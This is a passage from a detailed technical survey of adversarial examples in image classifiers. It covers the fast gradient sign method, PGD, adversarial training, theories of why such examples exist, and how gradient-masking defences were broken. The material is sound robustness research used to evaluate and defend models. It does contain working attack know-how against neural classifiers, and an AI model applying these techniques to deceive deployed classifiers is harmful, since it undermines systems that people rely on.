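Here x is the original input, y the right answer, f the network and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL contains, for each input value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function turns each of these rates into +1, −1 or 0. The budget ε sets how far each value moves, and x′ is the adversarial example.

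Suppose the gradient of the loss at three pixels is 0.8, −0.003 and 0.1, and each pixel can change by at most 0.25. The method changes the pixels by +0.25, −0.25 and +0.25. The second pixel hardly affects the loss but changes as much as the others, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and changing one less would not allow a larger change to another.

The method needs only one gradient calculation per image, while the optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues had used needs many. The method calculates the gradient by backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses to compute gradients for the parameters.

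Goodfellow and colleagues first applied the method to logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, trained to tell 3s from 7s. For this classifier, the method finds the most damaging change the budget allows, with no approximation. With a budget of 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The same pattern of changes works on every 3, and the reverse pattern works on every 7. To a person, the pattern looks unrelated to the difference between the two digits.

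The attack also worked on ten-class classifiers, including deep ones. The table gives each classifier's error rate on attacked test images and its average confidence in the wrong answers.

| Classifier | Data | Budget | Error under attack | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
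| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial-basis network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The budgets for the two datasets are not directly comparable, because the CIFAR-10 images had been rescaled so that their pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5.

The paper's best-known illustration is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled a gibbon after each pixel value was changed by at most 0.007. This limit corresponds to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can store, and people cannot see the change. The panda is a single example, but *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) cites later measurements on ImageNet in which one modern network had error rates of 63% to 69%, with limits between 2 and 32 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

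The radial-basis network was also wrong on more than half of the attacked digits, but its average confidence was only 1.2% on those mistakes, compared with 60.6% on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks naturally immune, meaning that their confidence is low when an attack makes them misclassify an image. This fits the linear explanation, because radial-basis units are strongly nonlinear. However, these networks also differ from maxout networks in other ways, including how well they generalise, so the comparison cannot show that linearity causes the difference in confidence.

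### The first practical adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried adding adversarial examples to the training data. They kept a pool of them, constantly replaced some with new ones, and mixed the pool with the original images. A small network trained this way had an error rate below 1.2% on clean MNIST digits, compared with about 1.3% for the best alternative they mention. The slow optimiser made larger experiments difficult.

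The fast gradient sign method made it cheap to attack the network at every step of training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on attacked images:

L̃ = α L(f(x), y) + (1 − α) L(f(x′), y), where x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

They set α to 0.5, which gives the two parts equal weight. The method recomputes x′ from the network's current parameters each time, so the adversarial examples change as the network trains.

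Logistic regression shows what this training does. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and call y(w·x + b) the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). The attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, so the loss on attacked images is

log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − margin)).

The paper prints this formula with y multiplying the whole exponent, which is correct only for y = +1. In the earlier example, where ε‖w‖₁ was 9.8, an image with a margin of 6 has a loss of about 0.002. The attack reduces its margin to −3.8 and raises its loss to about 3.8. Training can lower the loss under attack by shrinking the weights or increasing the margin.

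This resembles L1 weight decay, an older technique that adds a penalty proportional to ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But weight decay applies its penalty however large the margin is, while the effect of adversarial training fades once the margin is large enough. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network, even a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the error on the training images above 5%, while adversarial training worked well with a budget of 0.25. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later showed that, for small budgets, this kind of adversarial training is approximately the same as penalising the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries, with a coefficient of ε/2.

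Adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on clean digits, reducing a maxout network's error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%. The group then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used the error on attacked validation images to decide when to stop training. Four training runs gave an error rate of 0.77% and a fifth gave 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%, compared with 1.14% for the larger network without adversarial training. This average was the best reported for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, but it beat the previous best of 0.79% by only about one image in the test set of 10,000.

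The effect on attacked digits was much larger. The error rate under the fast gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its wrong answers.

Training on random noise did not have this effect. In two control experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random changes to each pixel, either adding or subtracting the full budget ε or drawing the change uniformly from −ε to +ε. The networks' error rates under attack were 86.2% and 90.4%, respectively, about the same as without any defence. Because its signs are random, noise almost never comes close to the harmful direction, so training on it gives a network little practice with harmful changes. The controls are good evidence that the benefit came from how the changes were chosen rather than from their size.

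A linear classifier cannot become robust in this way without losing accuracy, because it cannot hold its output steady around each training image and still give different images different answers. A network with a hidden layer can in principle do both, because with enough units it can approximate any reasonable function, but training may not find such a function. One obstacle is that the attack's sign function is flat except at zero, where it jumps, so the gradient used in training contains no information about how the attack will change when the parameters change.

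### Why the same images fool different networks

Szegedy and colleagues had compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. But rare, scattered points do not explain transfer well, because there is no obvious reason why two networks trained on separate images should have them in the same places.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches, because any sufficiently large change that tends to point along the gradient will raise the loss. To illustrate this, they moved an MNIST image of a 4 by different amounts along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method. The network's score for each digit changed almost linearly with the distance moved. The network recognised the 4 only in a narrow range around the original image and gave wrong answers over wide, continuous ranges. This was one image, but the method's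 high success rates also suggest that adversarial examples are not scattered points, since a single step of a fixed size would rarely land on one.

In the linear explanation, adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that is harmful for one is usually harmful for another. Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. If so, a linear classifier should make the same mistakes as a deep network on adversarial examples. To test this, they attacked a maxout network and gave the images it misclassified to softmax regression and to a radial-basis network.

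| | Softmax regression | Radial-basis network |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the maxout network's wrong answer | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Gave the same wrong answer, among images that both got wrong | 84.6% | 54.3% |

The first row depends heavily on how often each classifier was wrong. Dividing the first row by the second shows that softmax regression misclassified about 65% of these images and the radial-basis network about 29%. The second row is therefore the fairer comparison, and it shows that the linear classifier agreed with the deep network much more often than the radial-basis network did.

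The radial-basis network's 54.3% is well above the roughly 11% expected from guessing evenly among the nine wrong digits, but it is harder to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the network must behave partly like a linear classifier. Another possibility is that some digits look alike, so any classifier that misreads a 4 is likely to call it a 9. Comparing the classifiers' mistakes on ordinary digits would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper does not report this comparison.

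Earlier results on transfer from linear classifiers were mixed. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples against linear classifiers and tested them on two networks with hidden layers. Examples with an average change of 0.062 per pixel caused error rates of only 2% and 3.9%. Examples made against a linear classifier with much stronger weight decay caused error rates of about 48% and 47%, but they needed an average change of 0.14. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, more than twice as large, caused error rates of 5% or less. Changes in a direction found using a linear classifier can therefore cause errors in deeper networks, though they may have to be larger than those that fool the linear classifier.

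### Two explanations that failed

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a competing explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they learn only to assign labels. A generative model also learns what its inputs normally look like, so it might be confident only on realistic images. The generative model they tested, a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, had an error rate of 0.88% on clean MNIST digits and 97.5% under attack with a budget of 0.25. Generative training is therefore not enough by itself to protect a classifier, although this one experiment doesn't show whether another form of it could help.

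Another idea was that each network has its own quirks, which averaging several networks would cancel out. The group trained twelve maxout networks with different random seeds and averaged them. An attack designed against all twelve produced an error rate of 91.1%, and an attack designed against only one still produced 87.9%. Averaging helped very little, and the small difference between the two attacks is strong evidence that adversarial examples transfer between networks that differ only in their seeds.

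### Sufficient cause or main cause

For linear classifiers, the explanation is mathematically proven, and the experiment with 3s and 7s confirms it. Adversarial examples therefore do not require depth or nonlinearity.

The evidence is weaker that linearity is also the main cause in deep networks. The fast gradient sign method works on these networks, which shows that a linear approximation is good enough to find their errors. But a network could be vulnerable for another reason and still have a gradient that points towards its errors. The approximation also has limits. On ImageNet, error stayed between 63% and 69% while the budget grew sixteenfold, whereas a linear classifier's error would keep rising towards 100%. Fawzi and colleagues (2015) instead attribute the vulnerability to classifiers that are not flexible enough for the task.

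Goodfellow and colleagues also suggest a tension between making networks easy to train and making them hard to fool. As evidence, they report that their deep radial-basis networks had high training error, as did every other model they built with enough quadratic units to resist the attack. This fits the suggestion, but the training methods available in 2014 could equally explain the high error.

The results on adversarial training are convincing for the attack used in training, but one of them suggests a problem. Adversarial examples made against an undefended network caused an error rate of 19.6% in the defended one, slightly more than the 17.9% caused by examples made against the defended network itself. An attacker with full access to a network should do better than one without it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) cites this result as an early hint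 of the problem, and shows that training against a one-step attack can give a network misleading gradients, which weaken the attack without removing the errors. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), two CIFAR-10 networks trained on fast gradient sign examples had accuracies of 90.9% and 95.1% under that attack, but 0.0% under one that took several smaller steps.

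## Other explanations of why adversarial examples exist

As alternatives to the linear explanation, researchers have attributed adversarial examples to decision boundaries that run too close to the data, to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, to useful but fragile patterns in the data, and to networks that store more concepts than they have dimensions. More than one of these causes can operate in the same network.

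### Tilted decision boundaries

According to the linear explanation, small changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the output. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the output's response to the original image adds up in the same way, so extra pixels give the attacker no relative advantage. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, using MNIST digits at the original 28 × 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 × 200. Fooling the classifier on 99% of test digits took a change of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, a root mean square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

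Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability grows with image size, but their proof concerns untrained networks. An untrained network's weights are unrelated to the image, so the contributions of the image's pixels mostly cancel, while those of the attacker's changes add up. When images of digits are enlarged, neighbouring pixels repeat the same information and the trained weights match it, so the contributions of the image add up as well as those of the attacker's changes.

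Tanay and Griffin also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image had 10,000 pixels, with random noise in the left half and solid black or solid white in the right half. The classifier learned to ignore the noise and weight the pixels in the right half equally. Moving a black image to the decision boundary turned its right half grey, and moving it further turned that half white, so the resulting image belonged to the other class. Using a linear classifier on images with many pixels is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

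Another proposed explanation is that the decision boundary tilts towards the data. Images vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. If the boundary tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary, almost every image stays on the same side but ends up much closer to the boundary.

Suppose the data are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another. Increasing the boundary's tilt from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. But an image one unit from the centre in the first direction is now 0.16 units from the boundary instead of 0.99. Random noise still rarely changes the label, because it seldom points towards the boundary.

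In the classifiers of 3s and 7s, the tilt depended on regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small. Under strong regularisation, the classifier in effect compared each image with the average 3 and the average 7, and only clearly visible changes fooled it. The boundary tilted by up to 83° from this position when regularisation was weak. The classifier then fitted its training images almost perfectly but did worse on new ones, and small changes that looked like noise fooled it. Tanay and Griffin suggested that adversarial examples in deep networks also result from overfitting. But they tested only linear classifiers, and regularisation stopped working when they rescaled the pixels by a standard method before training. One such classifier had a test error of 1.5%, yet changes of length around 10^−18 fooled it.

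### How linear real networks are

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced ExactLine, which finds every border between a ReLU network's linear regions along a straight line between two inputs. It follows the line through the network layer by layer and marks each point where a unit switches on or off.

Sotoudeh and Thakur drew a line from each test image to a misclassified version made with the fast gradient sign method, and another to a version with random changes of the same size. The attack line crossed many regions, each of which the network treats linearly, whereas it would have stayed within one if the network were linear around the image. In one set of normally trained networks, the attack line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as the random line. The middle half of these ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so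 for about a quarter of the images the attack line crossed no more regions than the random one.

The attack line crossed many regions, and the slope changed substantially between them. Gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks also had up to five times fewer regions along such lines, but one would expect them to have more if too much linearity caused the vulnerability.

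These measurements rule out the strict version of the linear explanation, in which an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which the attack only needs the gradient to point in a direction that eventually leads to an error. The gradient did so for every image used in this experiment.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that adversarial examples exist for networks with random weights, like those of a network before training. Suppose the input has d values of typical size 1, so its length is about √d. With the usual scale of random weights, the output's size and its gradient's length are both about 1. Moving the input a few units along the gradient can therefore reverse the output's sign. One unit is about 3.6% of the input's length when d is 784,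 and about 0.26% for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values.

Montanari and Wu showed that one gradient step reverses the sign of an untrained network's output with a probability that approaches 1 as the input dimension d grows, while the step becomes a vanishing fraction of the input's length. The result holds for networks of any width. The proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input, and this is enough to make adversarial examples easy to find. The proof does not cover trained networks or explain why training should leave the vulnerability in place.

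### Errors close to almost every point

Szegedy and colleagues had conjectured that errors can be very rare and still lie close to almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* with an artificial task in 500 dimensions. Each input was a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network had to identify which sphere the point was on.

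After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere still found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The reason is that, in n dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Nearly all points therefore lie close to the equator, wherever one places the poles. Gilmer and colleagues proved that no set of errors of a given size has a greater average distance from random points than a cap around a pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins only 2.33 standard deviations, or 2.33/√n, from the equator. The table gives the largest possible average distance, calculated from their formula.

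| Dimensions | Error rate of 1% | Error rate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three types and found that the nearest error to a typical data point was about as far away as the theory allows. On this task, making a network much more robust requires making its error rate much lower. One type of network learned to separate the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited training data, so adversarial examples are not inevitable even here.

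Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images, treated as points in a cube whose sides are the pixel values from 0 to 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of that class, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has a density of 1. Then a random image of the class is either misclassified or within a Euclidean distance ε of an image that gets a different label, with probability at least

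1 − U e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

If a class were spread evenly over half the cube, U would be 2, and the probability for ε = 1 would be above 99.9%. A distance of 1 is small compared with the cube, whose opposite corners are 28 units apart for images of 784 pixels.

The bound depends on U, and real images may be far too concentrated for it to apply. If each of the 784 pixels varies over only a tenth of its range within a class, U is 10^784 and the bound is uninformative until ε exceeds about 17. A change of 14 is enough to turn any image of this size plain grey, so such a bound would be useless for small changes. The bound is also weak for the maximum norm. Shafahi and colleagues themselves conclude that the distribution of the data, rather than the number of dimensions, is the main cause of vulnerability.

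Geometry of this kind can also produce adversarial examples in untrained networks. The 2025 paper *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* uses a similar theorem about rotations to prove that they exist in random convolutional networks. But Montanari and Wu point out that these arguments show only that errors lie nearby, not why a single gradient step finds them so easily.

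### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial examples exploit real information in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robust if this average stays positive when an opponent changes every input, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

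Suppose a classifier has two independent, normally distributed measurements:

- The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.
- The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

The second measurement is more informative, because its averages are two standard deviations from zero. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 40x₂ and is right 98.7% of the time. A typical member of the first class scores 1 + 4 = 5, so lowering the second measurement by slightly more than 0.125 changes its classification. A classifier that uses only the first measurement still classifies a typical example correctly when that measurement changes by up to 1, but it is right only 84.1% of the time.

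The boundary of the more accurate classifier tilts steeply along a direction in which the data vary little, as Tanay and Griffin described. But here the tilt improves accuracy on new data, so it is not overfitting.

To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels looked wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on correctly labelled images.
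2. For each training image, they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that replaced each class with the next one in the list.
3. They altered the image slightly so that the first network assigned it to the target class. For CIFAR-10, the change had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, or about 0.009 per pixel value.
4. They labelled the altered image with the target class. To a person, the result might be a picture of a dog with the label "cat".
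5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone.
6. They tested the new network on unmodified test images with the correct labels.

The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a set of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, such as dogs and birds.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
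| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The results for the fixed rule are more striking, because a network that learned from the visible content would label every test image with the next class and score 0%. The new network must have learned from the small changes, so these contained information that also helps to classify ordinary images. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples exploit only accidents of one network's training.

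In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed fragile features by building new training images that kept only what an adversarially trained network responded to. After ordinary training on these images, a network had an accuracy of 85.4% on clean images and 48.2% under adversarial changes of length 0.25. After ordinary training on the original images, accuracy under the same changes was 4.5%. Vulnerability therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method.

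Gabriel Goh found that when Ilyas and colleagues assigned new labels at random, some visible features became slightly correlated with those labels, so part of the networks' accuracy may come from these features. He measured only a small effect, and it cannot explain the results when a fixed rule set the new labels, because visible features then predict the wrong class. Goh also noted that a feature could meet the definition of "non-robust" merely by combining a robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues reply that networks trained on such features would not have classified the test images correctly, but they accept that their definition is loose enough to include them.

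Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples without using non-robust features. These examples do not transfer between networks, and networks trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, but argue that networks will remain vulnerable as long as they can use non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs" and treats them as a separate kind.

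### Concepts that share dimensions

Superposition could explain how fragile features arise inside a network. Each layer represents its input as a list of numbers, and researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions. A network in superposition represents more than n concepts, so some of their directions are not perpendicular and the concepts interfere with each other. The interference does little harm if few concepts are present at once.

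Suppose a network stores three concepts as directions in two dimensions, with cat as (1, 0), dog as (0, 1) and truck as (0.6, −0.8). It represents an image by multiplying each direction by the evidence for that concept and adding the results. To read a concept, it multiplies the representation by the concept's direction, number by number, and adds the products. It then chooses the concept with the highest reading.

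| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the original image | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Reading | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| Evidence in the altered image | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Reading | 0.56 | 0.52 | −0.08 |

The network correctly labels the original image a dog. Adding a little evidence for a truck changes the representation from (0.5, 0.6) to (0.56, 0.52), so the network now labels it a cat. The evidence for cat and dog has not changed, and dog still has the most. If the representation had three dimensions and the directions for cat, dog and truck were perpendicular, adding the truck evidence would not have changed the readings for cat and dog.

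Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how many features were present at a time, since such networks use more superposition when fewer features are present. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, apart from a dip where pairs of features took opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and average interference was about twice as high in ordinary networks as in adversarially trained ones.

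Gorton and Lewis could neither control superposition nor measure it directly in ResNet18, a small image network, so they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximately rebuild a layer's activity from a few directions at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. A multi-step attack also raised the number of active directions in the last layer they examined from 126 to 351, but the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis consider superposition a possible main cause of adversarial examples, but say their results could also fit several causes.

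In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. They trained small networks to pick the class with the most evidence, as in the example above, but with up to 90 classes. The overlaps between class directions determine the best attack, and the attacks an optimiser found had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with it (1 would mean the same direction). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples.

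Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, image classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of patches. They inserted a narrow layer before the output and used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between the classes in this layer cannot be the only reason they work.

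The correlation also rose in networks without a narrow layer when stronger weight decay, a common form of regularisation, made them use fewer dimensions. Regularisation might therefore increase this kind of vulnerability, whereas it reduced the tilt in Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition because networks stop representing non-robust features. Elimadi used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, with 30 strong features and 70 weak features that he treated as non-robust. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of these levels.

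The result is consistent with the explanation, but the experiment's design made it likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length. At the highest sparsity, that budget was roughly five times the size of an active weak feature, so the attack could easily erase a weak feature or create a false one. Features in real images may not divide so clearly into strong and weak.

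### What the explanations predict

The explanations lead to different expectations about transfer and adversarial training, but similar ones about random noise. Some entries below are inferences rather than predictions stated in the papers.

| Cause | Transfer between networks | Random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Occurs because networks learn similar weights | Effects on the output mostly cancel | Should make networks less linear |
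| Tilted boundaries | Occurs if boundaries tilt in similar directions | Rarely points towards the boundary | Should reduce the tilt |
| High-dimensional geometry | No clear prediction | Rarely reaches the small set of errors | Should help only by reducing ordinary errors |
| Non-robust features | Occurs because networks learn the same fragile features | Disturbs fragile features more than robust ones | Should remove fragile features, possibly at a cost in accuracy |
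| Superposition | Occurs if networks arrange concepts similarly | Interference mostly cancels | Should reduce superposition |

The weak effect of random noise is well established, but it does little to separate the explanations because nearly all of them predict it.

Two experiments tested predictions about transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled images with the fixed rule. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples, as one would expect if they shared fragile features with that network. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together. When the evidence for each class occurred independently, their small networks arranged the classes differently from one training run to the next, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Linking the classes in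 pairs raised this to 33%, and linking all of them in a circular pattern raised it to 98%. Both explanations may be right, since networks trained on the same data could share fragile features and also arrange them similarly.

Overfitting alone is a poor explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network also fooled networks trained on a separate set of digit images, which the quirks of a single training set cannot explain.

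The effects of adversarial training count against two of the predictions. ExactLine showed that robust networks are more linear, not less. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a lower clean accuracy than the ordinary one (90.8% against 95.3%), but its robust accuracy against changes of length 0.5 was 70.9%, compared with 0% for the ordinary network. So on real images, unlike on the two spheres, robustness can improve while ordinary errors increase.

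The evidence on the other three causes is less complete. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training reduces tilt. The only direct evidence for the removal of fragile features comes from Elimadi's small networks, although the second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports it indirectly. Adversarial training reduces superposition in small networks, and apparently in ResNet18. It is not yet known whether reducing superposition directly would make a full-size network robust.

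## How worst-case behaviour is measured with attacks and guarantees

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method can do it efficiently for large ones. Researchers therefore use attacks to find an upper bound and certificates to find a lower bound.

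A successful attack proves that the network fails on one input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the network is safe there, because a different search might succeed. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the network's answer, but a network can also be safe on inputs for which nobody has found a proof. Suppose attacks fool a network on 40 of 100 images, and certificates cover 35 others that it classifies correctly. Neither method settles the remaining 25, so the robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%.

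Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are sometimes close. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked an MNIST network trained with certification in mind. With a budget of 0.3 per pixel, their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, and a certificate guaranteed 93.32%. For most networks, certified accuracy is far lower than accuracy under attack or has not been computed. Published robust accuracies are usually upper bounds from attacks.

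### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method takes one large step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack since 2017, takes many small ones and recomputes the gradient each time. For a budget of ε per pixel and a step size of α, it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel.
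3. Move each pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) ).

Suppose a pixel has an original value of 0.50, and the attack has a budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.02. If the pixel starts at 0.51 and the gradient is positive, it moves to 0.53. The next step would take it to 0.55, but the projection returns it to 0.53. If changes to other pixels then make the gradient negative, the pixel goes back to 0.51, a correction that a one-step attack cannot make.

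PGD might still get stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss, even though the loss is higher elsewhere. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were almost equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find changes with much higher loss, but accepted that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

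### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as the problem of finding the parameters θ that minimise the worst-case risk:

min over θ of E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over all δ of size at most ε.

Each training step approximately solves the attacker's inner problem by running PGD on a batch of images, then works on the developer's outer problem by adjusting the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this because it implies that the gradient at the worst-case input can be used to lower the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither holds for ReLU networks under PGD, but the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

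For CIFAR-10, the attack used in training took seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Each weight update therefore needed eight gradient calculations instead of one. The table gives the trained network's accuracy on test images under different attacks with the same budget.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
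| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an ordinary network | 86.0% |

Every figure is an upper bound on the same robust accuracy, so the lowest is the most informative. Testing with only the fast gradient sign method would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 10 points. The same kind of network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training, so the protection lowered it by about 8 points.

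Network size mattered more in training against PGD than in ordinary training. Small networks that could learn to classify clean MNIST digits gave every image the same label when trained against PGD, while larger ones reached a lower worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues' explanation is that a boundary that stays some distance from every training image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images.

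### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences looked better than adversarial training until someone attacked them properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they denied attackers a useful gradient without removing the model's errors.

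Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying an image. A tiny change to a pixel of 0.52 still rounds to 0.5, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Raising the pixel to 0.56 would change the rounded value to 0.6 and might cause an error. Athalye and colleagues got around such defences by computing the network's output with the rounding, but the gradient as if rounding left the pixels unchanged. Against defences that alter the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

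These techniques reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences when tested without any added adversarial training. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The training method of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of a hidden gradient: one-step attacks do better than iterative ones, attacks without access to the network do better than attacks with it, random search finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss, or an unlimited perturbation budget fails to bring accuracy to zero. The network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on adversarial examples in 2014 had shown the second sign.

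Developers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, but these tests often missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen recent defences they studied, although nearly all the developers had tried adaptive attacks. Most of the defences added no robustness. The successful attacks used only known tools and were simpler than the developers' own. Some developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

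A defence combined with adversarial training was sometimes less robust than adversarial training alone. If the defence hides the gradient, the attack used in training finds few real errors, so the network learns little. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences.

### A standard attack and a public ranking

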